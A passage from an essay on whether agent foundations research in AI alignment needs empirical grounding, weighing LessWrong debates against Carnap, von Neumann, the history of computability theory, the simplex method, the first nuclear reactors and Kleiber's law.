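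In the same post he complicates this either-or choice by suggesting that a solution to alignment could have several self-contained parts at different levels of abstraction. Decision theory might belong at a higher level than induction, the theory of learning from experience, though he offers this only as an easy example. If something like this is true, the future textbook could have a purely mathematical chapter on decision theory followed by a chapter on induction that relies on general facts about our universe. There would then be no single answer to whether the theory in the book was self-contained.

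Even if the outcomes exclude each other, the attitudes people can take now do not. A patient either has measles or does not, and a blood test will not change that, but it is still meaningful for a doctor to order one.

### The finished theory and the search for it

Fernand0 argues that agent foundations does not need experiments because a finished theory of agency would need none. The premise uses "agent foundations" to mean a body of theorems, but the conclusion answers the critics only if the term covers what researchers are doing now.

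Philosophers of mathematics often separate how people discover a result from how they justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* includes several statements of this difference. Imre Lakatos complained that the usual presentation of mathematics, with axioms before theorems, "hides the struggle" that produced them. George Pólya wrote that mathematics looks deductive in Euclid's presentation but like an experimental science while someone is making it. James Franklin pointed out that anyone can produce conjectures, and that a mathematician must decide which ones deserve the time.

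Someone who believes that only proof justifies mathematics can accept all of this, since it may concern only discovery. Fernand0 can accept it too, because he already allows that working out which parts of a theory to pursue is valuable and lies outside the theory. But then he and the critics disagree much less than his title suggests. There is no finished theory of agency yet, so someone who asks the field to use more observation can only be asking it to do so in the search for one.

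These remarks about mathematics do not show that researchers should study brains or language models. When a mathematician experiments, the experiment is usually a calculation. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but people can check it for one even number after another. *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (Paseau 2023) uses it as a case study of how mathematicians can have evidence for a claim without a proof, but all of the evidence for the conjecture is itself mathematical.

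A further reason for agent foundations to look outside is that its theory is supposed to be about things in the world. A valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the axioms are. People once trusted the axioms of geometry because they seemed self-evident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry in the 19th century showed that an axiom can seem self-evident without being a necessary truth. The starting points of agent foundations include definitions of "agent", "goal" and "belief". Such definitions can be consistent with one another and still describe nothing that exists or that anyone is likely to build.

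Altair has a more careful version of Fernand0's view, which allows for the search. Writing on LessWrong in August 2025, he said that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computability, even though people are general-purpose computers and he had plenty of them to look at. Nothing in his life had pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. In Altair's view, experience has to direct the mind to the right concepts, but after that researchers do not necessarily need more information from experiments. This leaves open whether experience has already directed researchers to the right concept of an agent. If it has, they can get on with the proofs. But a researcher with the wrong concept may feel just as sure, and would need some way of finding out that it was wrong.

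### What a test could add

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a test might help. Suppose a researcher gives a candidate formalism, meaning a particular set of definitions, a 10% chance of being the right one. A theorem shows that any agent fitting the definitions will behave in a certain way in a certain situation, and supporters of the formalism claim that people fit the definitions. An experimenter puts people in that situation. The right formalism would pass this test 80% of the time (it might fail because the experimenter measured the wrong thing), and a wrong one would pass 30% of the time by luck. If the formalism passes, the researcher's confidence should become

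$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.08}{0.35} \approx 23\%,$$

and if it fails,

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.02}{0.65} \approx 3\%.$$

Passing one test more than doubles the researcher's confidence in the formalism, though the formalism is still probably wrong. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise that confidence to about 44%.

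Suppose there are ten rival formalisms, one of which is right, and each starts with a 10% chance of being the right one. On average 3.5 of them will pass the test, and the right one will pass four times out of five. A researcher who doesn't have time to develop all ten therefore has a good reason to start with those that pass. The test result doesn't change any theorem in any of the ten. A later textbook could leave out the experiment and present a theory as self-contained as Fernand0 wants, even though the test may have helped people find that theory sooner.

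The test is useful only because right formalisms pass it 80% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. If both passed equally often, the researcher would still give the formalism a 10% chance of being right after any result. Someone who thinks today's AI models are too unlike the powerful agents of the future could say that tests on them have this fault. That would be a serious objection to those tests, but it depends on what today's models are like, and a person can make it only if the request for a test was meaningful.

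The starting figure of 10% may be generous. The anonymous critic of Altair's post wrote that for every mathematical model that predicts a complex system well, there are a million similar-looking ones that fail. Taken literally, this gives a formalism a starting chance of about one in a million. A single pass would raise that to less than three in a million, and the formalism would need about fourteen passes in a row to reach an even chance. Researchers would then have to use every kind of evidence they could get.

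Some of that evidence could be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues cited as a point in favour of logical induction that its single definition implies many properties others had proposed separately. If right formalisms tend to have this feature more often than wrong ones, proving that a formalism has it can raise the probability that the formalism is right, just as an experimental result can. So the example does not prove that agent foundations strictly needs observation, since a lucky or very gifted researcher might succeed without it. The example does make sense of the weaker claim that observation would improve the chances of success, which may be all a critic means by asking for "more" grounding.

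### Questions inside and outside a framework

Fernand0 says that people cannot debate within computability theory whether parts of it are a waste of time, because the theory can describe only computation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a similar point about science in general, and using that point is Fernand0's best chance of defending the word "meaningless".

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) says that a person who wants to talk about a new kind of thing first adopts rules for doing so, which he calls a linguistic framework. People can then ask *internal* questions, which they answer using those rules. Within the framework of numbers, they can use logic to answer "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" Within the framework of everyday things, they can answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking. An *external* question, such as whether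 numbers really exist, concerns the framework as a whole. Carnap calls this a pseudo-question because he cannot think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. He thinks the only real question left is the practical one of whether to adopt the framework.

If researchers adopt exact definitions of an agent and its goals, whether a theorem follows from them is an internal question that only a proof can settle. Carnap would say that a critic who then asks for evidence that the definitions are *true* mistakes a way of talking for a claim about the world, since adopting a framework cannot be judged true or false. On this reading, Fernand0 would be right to call the request meaningless.

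But Carnap also says that a framework can be more or less "expedient" and "fruitful" for its purpose, and that this is a factual question. In one of his examples, physicists choose to use three coordinates for space. The choice is not an assertion, but ordinary observation strongly suggests it. If someone confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that balls pass out of sealed boxes at séances, he thinks it might be advisable to use four. A researcher could argue about agency in the same way. If people and AI models kept making choices that no single set of preferences could describe, the old definitions would be less useful than people had hoped, though not false, and that would be a reason to try a framework built on some other idea.

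The critics who want researchers to choose definitions by observing agents can therefore put their request in Carnap's terms. They are asking how fruitful a framework is, which Carnap regards as a matter of degree that a yes-or-no question can't adequately address. It makes sense to ask for *more* evidence on a matter of degree. Fernand0's argument allows only two answers because he asks whether the theory will exist and says little about how well a candidate theory is doing.

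Carnap's view does not support critics who want abstract work to stop, either. He thought it harmful to forbid a way of talking before people had tried it in practice. He wanted researchers to be free to use whatever ways of talking seemed useful to them, and he expected the useless ones to disappear in time.

Philosophers still argue about Carnap's distinction. Carnap reports in a note that W. V. Quine saw no sharp line between logical and factual truth, or between adopting a language and accepting a claim made in it. If Quine was right, Fernand0 cannot separate the a priori from the empirical as cleanly as he does at the start of his argument. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, says that most philosophers think the distinction was refuted long ago, largely because of Quine, but he argues that Quine's criticisms leave its central points "quite untouched".

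Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) discusses an influential reading by Matti Eklund, on which a framework is a natural language such as English. On that reading, anyone who asks in English whether agent foundations needs more observation is asking an ordinary internal question, so Carnap's distinction does not help Fernand0. The dispute about agency does not depend much on who wins this argument, because Carnap and Quine agreed about how to choose a language for science. Carnap quotes with approval Quine's advice of "tolerance and an experimental spirit".

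### Mathematics far from its source

Fernand0 assumes that a body of proofs, once it exists, doesn't need experience. The mathematician John von Neumann thought otherwise, even about pure mathematics. He argued in *The Mathematician* (1947) that much of the best mathematics has empirical origins. Geometry began as something like a natural science. The calculus came from practical and physical problems, including Kepler's attempts to measure the volume of kegs and Newton's work on mechanics. Nobody could state it rigorously for more than 150 years after Newton, yet mathematicians made some of their most important advances in that period.

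So far this concerns only discovery, and Fernand0 could agree with it. But von Neumann thought that geometry never quite lost its connection with experience, even after Euclid gave it axioms. For centuries mathematicians wondered whether Euclid's fifth postulate, about parallel lines, followed from the others, and they eventually settled the question by purely mathematical means. In von Neumann's account, however, physics "had the final say", because general relativity made people revise their views about how geometry relates to the world. Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, but physicists found that another geometry described space better, which they could not have learned by proof.

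Von Neumann also wrote that when a mathematical subject loses touch with its empirical source for too long, it tends to follow the line of least resistance and split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". The only remedy he could see was "the re-injection of more or less directly empirical ideas", which he considered necessary to keep a subject alive. Fernand0 holds that nobody can coherently believe that a field of proofs needs more empirical input, but von Neumann believed this about mathematics.

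Von Neumann's essay is not strong evidence that he was right. He told readers they would get "one man's not-too-well systematized impressions", and that many mathematicians probably did not share all of his views. He said it would be easy to give examples of subjects that had degenerated, but gave none because they would be too technical. He did give examples that favour abstract work. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in mind, and both later became very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century. He also thought a subject could safely stay abstract if its neighbours had closer links to experience, or if people with exceptionally good taste were guiding it.

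Agent foundations may qualify for one of these exemptions. Researchers can take ideas from the neighboring fields of machine learning, neuroscience and economics. Soares relied on taste when he said that MIRI chooses its problems partly by mathematical intuition. The field is also young, and von Neumann expected trouble mainly in old subjects. But it builds on older material. Garrabrant and colleagues built logical induction from the theory of computation and a betting argument for the laws of probability, both of which were already abstract.

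One contrast in the essay counts against leaving everything to taste. Von Neumann observed that problems in theoretical physics usually come from outside, when an experiment conflicts with the accepted theory, and physicists have to resolve the conflict. Mathematicians can drop a problem and take up another, and they judge success mainly by aesthetic standards. Researchers in agent foundations have a purpose that comes from outside, as physicists do, but they choose their problems much as mathematicians do. If they follow beauty into a useless area, they may produce good mathematics but will have done nothing for AI safety, and they may not realise it for years.

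### What the commenters said

One commenter on Fernand0's post wrote that many people want to use agent foundations to solve alignment. The commenter argued that the theory might not need empirical grounding to be sound, but that it would have to describe today's examples of the alignment problem to help solve it.

The person who replied agreed that this would be the most satisfying outcome, but thought there might be another. People might come to understand some agents that are more powerful than the dangerous ones but simpler in structure, and use these for protection. Similarly, chemists can't characterise every possible compound, but they know how to make simpler materials to contain them.

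If this worked, researchers could protect people from language models without a theory of language models. But before relying on a simple, powerful agent, they would still need to examine what they had built to confirm that it had the simple structure described in the theory and was more powerful than the systems it was guarding against. Chemists similarly trust glass flasks because people have found out which substances attack glass. Fernand0 could describe this checking as implementation, but people would have to do it before the theory could protect anyone.

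Another commenter, who said they did not follow the field closely, asked what "empirical grounding" meant and whether it was a matter of setting parameters. As an example, they said that one general description covers all polygons, but interesting ideas such as symmetry appear only when someone restricts the parameters. They assumed Fernand0 meant something else, because a self-contained theory ought to include descriptions with parameters, and asked for more detail.

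The argument that there is no middle position has a gap. A theory of agents might be complete as mathematics and still leave some quantities unspecified, such as how much memory an agent has or how long it can think before it acts. A mathematician can study all the possible values, but somebody has to measure real systems to learn which values they have, and a researcher with limited time may want to study those first. The theory would then be self-contained, and the people developing it would still have a good reason to want more data.

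### The argument against each request

Fernand0's argument is strongest against critics who want researchers to apply the mathematics to current models or to build something that works. Making a useful tool from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-updating programs would not make its proofs any more valid, so the argument would refute a critic who rejected a theorem until someone had built a product with it. But Dewey looked for applications to judge how likely the research was to help and whether to fund it. The computer scientist who wanted working software was also judging what the research was good for. Fernand0 says only that such questions lie outside the theory, and he allows that they can be valuable, so he refutes neither request.

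The request for results that outsiders can judge also survives, because a proof could meet it. A researcher who produced part of the self-contained theory that Fernand0 hopes for would partly meet it.

Showell's request for predictions is harder to classify. No observation can refute a theorem, so a failed prediction counts against the theorem combined with the claim that a particular system is an agent in the theorem's sense. A theorist can always reject that claim and keep the theory. Fernand0 is right that the mathematics survives, but anyone who applies it to an AI system also relies on that claim, and Showell was asking for reasons to believe the combination. The argument does give researchers another reason to decide in advance which systems a theory covers and how to measure its terms.

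The request to choose definitions by observing real agents conflicts most directly with Fernand0's view, because it concerns what goes into the theory. His argument would defeat this request if researchers could recognise the right definition of an agent by thought alone, but he takes that assumption from his definition of the field and does not argue for it separately. Altair argues that people already have the experience they need, though the anonymous commenter disputed this. If Altair is right, the request is unnecessary, but the commenter was still asking for something definite.

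## What computability theory and other sciences show about theory without experiments

Fernand0 and Altair both take computability theory as their model for a theory of agency. Fernand0 uses it as his example of a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, and Altair points out that people worked out much of it before they had computers. How far the comparison helps them depends on which parts of the theory Turing and his contemporaries proved and which they had to judge some other way.

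### What Turing did in 1936

Logicians in the 1920s wanted a general test for whether any given formula of first-order logic, a standard language for mathematical reasoning, was provable. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic. Its German name is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. The test had to be an effective method, meaning one that a person can carry out with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps and without ingenuity, such as long division.

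Anyone who found a test could show it to others, but proving that no test existed required a claim about every effective method, and the informal idea of "effective" was too vague for that. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced it with an exact definition. He imagined a machine that reads a paper tape divided into squares, one square at a time. The machine is in one of a finite number of conditions. Its condition and the symbol it is reading determine whether it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next.

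Turing defended the definition by describing a person doing sums. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated for a living. A person has limited memory and can use only a finite number of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. A person can also take in only a few symbols at once. Turing noted that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. If the clerk left the desk after every step, a note saying how to go on would be enough to resume the work, so the machine needs nothing beyond what such a note could record.

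He then described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine if someone writes a description of that machine on its tape. He also found a task that no machine can do. Each machine has a number that encodes its instructions. Suppose a machine D could tell from this number whether the machine it belongs to will go on printing digits forever. Turing used D to build another machine, H:

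1. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses D to test each one.
2. Whenever D approves a number, H works out one digit of that machine's output and prints it. It takes the first digit from the first approved machine, the second digit from the second, and so on.
3. Eventually H reaches its own number. D can't reject it, because H is built to go on printing forever.
4. If D approves it, H has to work out the very digit that it is about to print. To do so it must repeat all its own work up to this point, where it meets the same instruction again. It never prints another digit, so D was wrong to approve it.

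D therefore cannot exist. Turing used this result to prove that no machine can decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable.

### Why the definitions agreed, and what convinced Gödel

The proof is about machines, but Hilbert had asked about effective methods. To answer him, Turing also needed the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that for any effective method, one of his machines can carry it out. Turing wrote that all arguments for the thesis must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", since it links an exact idea to an informal one.

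Alonzo Church, an American logician, had published the same answer to Hilbert a few months earlier. His definitions did not mention machines. One covered the functions that a person can calculate by a certain kind of repeated substitution, and another covered the "recursive" functions, which other logicians had been studying. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing proved in an appendix that his machines compute exactly those functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this agreement came as a surprise, and the logicians took it as evidence that they had found the right definition.

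The definitions agree because any computation under one can be reproduced under the others. Substituting one expression for another is rote work with symbols, so a machine can do it. In the other direction, a mathematician can encode the tape's contents and the machine's position and state as a single number, so that each move becomes a simple calculation with that number. Extra equipment, such as a second tape, can make a machine faster but can't let it compute anything new.

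Kurt Gödel seems to have accepted the Church-Turing thesis only after reading Turing's explanation of why a person working by rote could do nothing that a Turing machine could not. Agreement between definitions had not convinced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes a letter of November 1935 in which Church reported that Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church also wrote that Turing's definition had the more immediate intuitive appeal.

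Gödel's hesitation is a warning for agent foundations, because one of the best logicians of the century rejected Church's definition even though it picked out the right functions. Alex Altair expects a theory of agency to win acceptance by striking experts as right. In a dialogue on how fields acquire paradigms, he and Elizabeth discuss whether reducing confusion is useful if it predicts nothing. Altair thinks someone will publish a framework and everyone who reads it will say, "Oh yeah, they nailed it." He cites Turing's machines and Claude Shannon's theory of information as precedents. But he concedes that people can feel their confusion has gone even when their beliefs still make no sense.

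An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* summarises the evidence that logicians have collected for the thesis since the 1930s. Every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Every known way of making new effectively calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. A single rote procedure that no Turing machine could follow would refute the thesis. In 1936 the logician Emil Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition and so hidden "the need of its continual verification".

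Philosophers and logicians still disagree about whether the thesis can be proved. Saul Kripke argued that it follows from a theorem of Gödel's if every computation is a deduction and first-order logic can express every deduction. Turing thought a closely related claim was better suited to "propaganda" than to proof. If Kripke is right, the thesis can be part of the self-contained network that Fernand0 describes, but people still have to decide whether Kripke's assumptions are true of human calculation.

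This history supports part of what Altair says. Turing knew about clerks, numerals and the limits of human memory from ordinary life, without needing a laboratory. But the concept he was defining had many clear cases. Everyone agreed that long division is an effective method and that guessing is not. People don't agree about whether evolution is an agent, or about which parts of human behaviour are agentic, so a proposed definition of agency has fewer clear cases to match.

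### What Turing was trying to do

In his post on LessWrong, Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and was not doing mathematics for its own sake. A commenter, gjm, doubted this and thought that Turing's practical work on machines grew out of the theory. Another, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve Hilbert's problem. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version and welcomed the doubt.

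The evidence favours the commenters. Turing named the decision problem in the title of his paper. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, lectured on the problem in 1935 with Turing in the audience, and said in a recorded interview, "I believe it all started because he attended a lecture of mine". Newman remembered telling the class that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and perhaps that a machine could do it. Turing then asked what sort of machine. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* also gives the decision problem as his inspiration. He could not have been trying to improve an existing general-purpose electronic computer, because nobody had built one yet.

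Altair can accept this correction and keep his main point, since Turing still produced, without experiments, a theory that engineers later found useful. But the correction also shows that Turing had an advantage, because Hilbert's problem was famous before he defined anything and logicians could recognise an answer to it. A researcher who defines agency today has no agreed problem of this kind to test the definition on. Making AI safe is a goal, but nobody can tell from a definition and a few theorems whether they have achieved it.

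### Where facts about our universe come in

Even in computability theory, some important claims depend on what the universe is like. Fernand0 shows this himself in *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, where he describes four levels at which people can define computation:

- what a Turing machine can or cannot produce;
- how computable problems divide into complexity classes, according to how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger;
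- what anyone can compute in our universe;
- what a real computer does, whether it consists of chips, neurons or something else.

The proof that Turing's and Church's definitions agree belongs to the most abstract level. Dividing problems into classes adds detail without making anything at that level false. Fernand0 brings in physical facts when he asks what is possible in our universe. His example is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, according to which people can solve a problem in practice only if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in its size.

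A machine that takes a billion steps a second solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second if the problem needs $n^3$ steps, and in about 40 trillion years if it needs $2^n$. Fernand0 calls the thesis a fact about our universe, although a very general one, since universes with quite different physics might share it. It is also only a rule of thumb, because a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. The anonymous critic under Altair's post similarly complained that complexity theory would matter much less if nobody could say where its results apply in practice.

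Physics can also matter at the top of Fernand0's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Within two moments it finishes infinitely many steps and can find out whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. Turing's thesis is about people with pencil and paper, so this machine does not refute it. But what *machines* can compute depends partly on physics, and the encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether a real machine could go beyond effective methods.

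Quantum computing is an example from real physics. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a computer using quantum effects could factor whole numbers in polynomial time. The best known methods for ordinary computers take much longer on large numbers. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly, so Shor's result didn't change which functions are computable. But it did change what researchers believe people could compute in practice, and they defined a new complexity class for the problems that quantum computers can solve quickly.

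Altair correctly cites quantum computing as a case where theory came before the machines. But that theory depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists adopted in the early 20th century because their measurements contradicted the older physics. Thinking about the word "computation" would probably not have led anyone to quantum mechanics.

Fernand0 suggests finding the level at which a solution to alignment belongs by asking how different a universe could be before the solution stopped working. For instance, it might still work in a universe with different physics but the same mathematics. The proofs in *Logical Induction* would hold in such a universe. A theory of Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents might apply to fewer universes, because physics determines how much thinking an agent can do with a given amount of time and matter.

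### The simplex method

In one part of the theory of computation, practice led theorists to change what they were trying to prove. Linear programming is the problem of getting the best total within a set of limits, such as finding the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its labour and materials. The mixes within these limits form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best mix, at least one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better.

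Dantzig reported in 1963 that on problems with fewer than 50 constraints, the simplex method usually took fewer than one and a half steps per constraint and rarely as many as three. A problem with 40 constraints would usually take fewer than 60 steps. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which Dantzig's rule visits every corner. In 40 dimensions the cube has $2^{40}$ corners, so the method takes more than a trillion steps. The two results are consistent because Dantzig counted steps on typical problems, while Klee and Minty proved a theorem about the worst case.

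Complexity theorists usually judged a method by its worst case, and by that standard the simplex method for linear programming was bad. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. In practice it was much slower than the simplex method, so an engineer who relied on the worst-case theory would have chosen the poorer method.

Karl Heinz Borgwardt and Stephen Smale proved in the early 1980s that versions of the simplex method are fast on average over randomly generated problems. But factories and airlines don't generate their problems at random. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise, which they called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst problem possible, and then small random errors disturb its numbers. They measured a method by

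$$\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\,T(A+\sigma G)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the list of numbers that defines the problem, scaled to a standard size, $G$ is a list of random errors drawn from a bell curve, $\sigma$ sets how large the errors are, and $T$ is the number of steps the method takes. With $\sigma=0$ this is the worst case. When $\sigma$ is very large, the errors swamp the opponent's choice and the result is close to an average over random problems.

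Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this quantity grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$. The long path around Klee and Minty's cube depends on very precise numbers, so small errors are likely to destroy it.

The evidence behind this work was the small number of steps people had counted on practical problems. Spielman and Teng did not measure whether errors in real data resemble their random ones, and in one respect the two differ. Most numbers in a large practical problem are exactly zero, because most products don't use most materials, and random errors would make all of them nonzero. Spielman and Teng's first bound involved the 86th power of the number of constraints, so it could not have predicted Dantzig's 60 steps. Later researchers greatly reduced the powers.

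Fernand0 could reply that Spielman and Teng chose a new question and did not ground a theory. Klee and Minty's 1972 theorem is still true, and he already places the choice of what to study next outside the theory. But smoothed analysis also consists of definitions and proofs, and its central definition exists because people saw that the old measure predicted real performance poorly. The critics want something very similar when they ask researchers to choose definitions by observing real agents. The Open Philanthropy adviser who recommended studying AlphaGo wanted MIRI to make a similar change of question.

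### The selection effect and aysja's reply

Computability theory might be an unusual success. The anonymous critic on LessWrong had said that people remember only the mathematics that turned out to be useful, and saw the same selection effect in stories about scientists. Einstein supposedly said that if observations had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The critic said this story is memorable but unlike most of the history of science. People have formalised some intuitive ideas, such as computation, very neatly, and have failed with others. Comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is one of the ideas that can be formalised well.

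The commenter aysja replied with a list of ideas that came mainly from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, and Turing machines. The commenter agreed that there is a selection effect but said it applies to experiments too, since people also forget most of them. A low success rate doesn't make an approach a bad bet if its rare successes are valuable enough, and aysja thought these successes accounted for a very large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that these theories succeeded because scientists later checked them against experiments, and that throwing out failed results is how science is supposed to work.

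The examples differ in how much they depended on observation. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and seems to produce useful work without expending any energy. Szilard argued in 1929 that the demon must expend energy to gain information by measuring the molecules. Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett later concluded that the unavoidable energy use comes from erasing the demon's memory. Szilard's answer was thus corrected by further theory, and experimenters measured the energy used in erasing memory in 2012. Turing's theory needed the least help from experiments. The critic's claim that work of this kind has "failed universally" is therefore too strong.

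Neither of them counted cases. A fair count would have to include failed attempts to define intuitive ideas, such as the definitions of knowledge that philosophers have proposed since 1963, when Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the traditional one. None of these definitions is as widely accepted as Turing's definition of computability. The history of science shows that a theory of agency could succeed without experiments, but without such a count it gives no useful estimate of how likely that is.

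Researchers also disagree about which sciences are a good comparison. The critic quoted an old exchange in which Villiam, a LessWrong user, compared the search for a theory of rationality with the search for the paths of the planets, where the people who expected simple curves were wrong about circles but their successors found the answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that sociologists who want to know what makes people happy might spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. Ngo then commented under Altair's post that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He did not explain there what had changed his mind.

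### Cosmology and the first reactors

Altair gives two examples from physics: cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it, and nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions mostly right on the first attempt. He cites no sources for either, and the history supports his argument less than he suggests.

Cosmologists cannot rerun the universe, but they have depended on observation throughout. In 1917 Einstein assumed that the universe was static and added a term to his equations to keep it that way. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that more distant galaxies recede faster. From 1948 some cosmologists defended the elegant theory that the universe expands but always looks the same. It lost most of its support after 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwave radiation from every direction, much as the rival theory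 of a hot early universe had predicted. In 1998 measurements of exploding stars showed that the expansion is speeding up, which few cosmologists had expected. So a science can do without controlled experiments, as Altair says, but the critic was asking for contact with observation, which cosmologists had.

The first reactor depended even more on measurement. Chemists discovered nuclear fission by experiment in 1938, and few physicists had expected it. A chain reaction sustains itself only if each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next. Enrico Fermi's group measured the ratio of one generation to the one before, called $k$, in about 30 piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a reaction. An early result at Columbia University was 0.87. With purer materials and better arrangements, they found a value just above 1 in the summer of 1942. As they added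 layers to the full pile in Chicago, they counted neutrons and used the trend to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. It did so on 2 December 1942.

Later work included some surprises. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, lost power and shut down within hours of reaching a substantial level, because a form of xenon among its waste products was absorbing neutrons. The operators could overcome this only because the engineers had left room for extra fuel. That year, measurements also showed that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously too often for one of the two planned bomb designs, so the laboratory stopped trying to use plutonium in that design. The "Castle Bravo" hydrogen bomb test of 1954 released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would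 contribute almost nothing.

Fermi could be confident at the first attempt because he could safely measure a quantity, $k$, in small piles and use a theory to work out what the measurements implied for a large one. A theory of agency would be very useful if it supplied a similar number, which people could measure in a harmless system and use to predict when a stronger one would become dangerous. They would still need measurements to find out whether the number worked.

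### String theory

Showell compared agent foundations with string theory, drawing on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms. The comparison suggests that a theory might never reach the stage of measurement. Showell added that early computer science differed from agent foundations because its theorists could expect to run experiments one day.

Other commenters on LessWrong disagreed about string theory itself. Noosphere89 defended it as a leading theory because it accounts for everything physicists currently observe and also makes predictions, though these are hard to test. xpym had the impression that there are many string theories, all consistent with current observations, and no way to find the correct one in the foreseeable future. Mitchell Porter answered that many versions contain the known particles and forces, but typically also contain things nobody has seen. Porter thought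 the real test is whether a version gives the right particle masses and force strengths, which are hard to calculate, though physicists are getting better at it.

If Porter is right, string theorists can run a demanding test without a new experiment by comparing their calculations with numbers physicists have already measured. Agent foundations has no comparable numbers that a correct theory must reproduce. But string theorists study energies nearly a thousand trillion times higher than the largest particle collider reaches, while anyone can observe people, animals and AI models. To explain a lack of new experiments, string theorists can point to the size of the collider, but researchers in agent foundations would have to argue that the agents around them are the wrong kind or that their theory isn't ready.

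### Kleiber's law

Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, had at first expected researchers to prove something surprising about a class of agents that includes people and then check it by experiment. Altair's passage about Turing persuaded him that proofs might be enough. But he thought that agency might equally be like the systems that complexity scientists study, in which case a theory of it would look like neither computability theory nor string theory. Researchers can prove some neat results about these systems, but they have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour, and they can discover what to explain by noticing an unexpected regularity.

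His example was Kleiber's law. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber compared how much energy animals of different sizes use at rest and found that it grows roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. A simple argument from geometry gives a lower figure of about 460 times, assuming that animals lose heat through their skin and that skin area grows as the 2/3 power of mass.

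In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 from the way blood vessels branch. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are about the same size in every mammal, and each delivers energy at about the same rate. An animal with $N$ capillaries therefore uses energy in proportion to $N$.
2. When a vessel branches, the total cross-section of the branches equals that of the parent. The cross-section of the whole network is then the same at every level and proportional to $N$.
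3. The network has to reach every part of the body, so the length of the largest vessels grows as $N^{1/3}$.
4. The volume of blood is roughly cross-section times length, or $N \times N^{1/3} = N^{4/3}$. If blood makes up a fixed share of body mass $M$, then $M$ grows as $N^{4/3}$, and energy use grows as $M^{3/4}$.

This is a general theory that ignores most details of the animals, as a theory of agency would. But West and his colleagues knew which number to explain because Kleiber and others had measured it. Biologists still dispute the exponent. Some have reanalysed the data for mammals and found one closer to 2/3, and better proofs cannot settle who is right. If agency is like this, researchers will need measurements both to find the laws and to keep checking them.

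### How to tell which kind of theory agency needs

Bagiński said that he did not know what the theory would look like and regarded this as an open empirical question. He said the theory people need might be about something broader than agents, such as powerful optimisation. Another commenter, Kaarel, thought that even asking about the character of "a theory of agents" assumes too much. In his view, the study of thinking is already rich, including Darwin on evolution, Gödel on logic and Noam Chomsky on syntax, and it will keep branching without ending in one final theory.

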